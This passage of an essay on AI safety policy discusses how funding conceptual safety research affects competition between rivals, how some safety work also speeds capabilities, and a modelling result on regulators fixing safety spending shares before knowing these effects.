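Funding conceptual research carries less risk of falling behind rivals, because a government can do it without slowing anyone down. Chinese and American companies would have equal access to an answer about moral status or correction. A rival could still ignore the answer, as governments ignored the Franck committee.

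### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also improves capabilities. For example, a method that gets models to follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful. The AI Futures Project's proposal leaves 5% for capability research. The project assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research, doubling the effective amount.

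Gan tested how much a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the ten technologies where safety research didn't advance capabilities, the loss was at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk for the 11.5% sacrifice. When it did advance them, the loss could reach 5.9 points, even if customers could use all the computing power that capability research later freed. The regulator would have set aside too little for safety, because safety work was speeding up progress and so customers gave up less than expected. Gan concludes that finding out whether safety work advances capabilities would be more valuable than finding out whether it is weak.

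Much conceptual research should do little to advance AI capabilities. An essay on whether it is wrong to delete a model won't help anyone build a faster one, and its author would lose nothing under a rule that companies must publish their safety work. But if a theory of how an agent should reason were good enough for safety engineers to use, capability researchers could use it too as soon as it was published.
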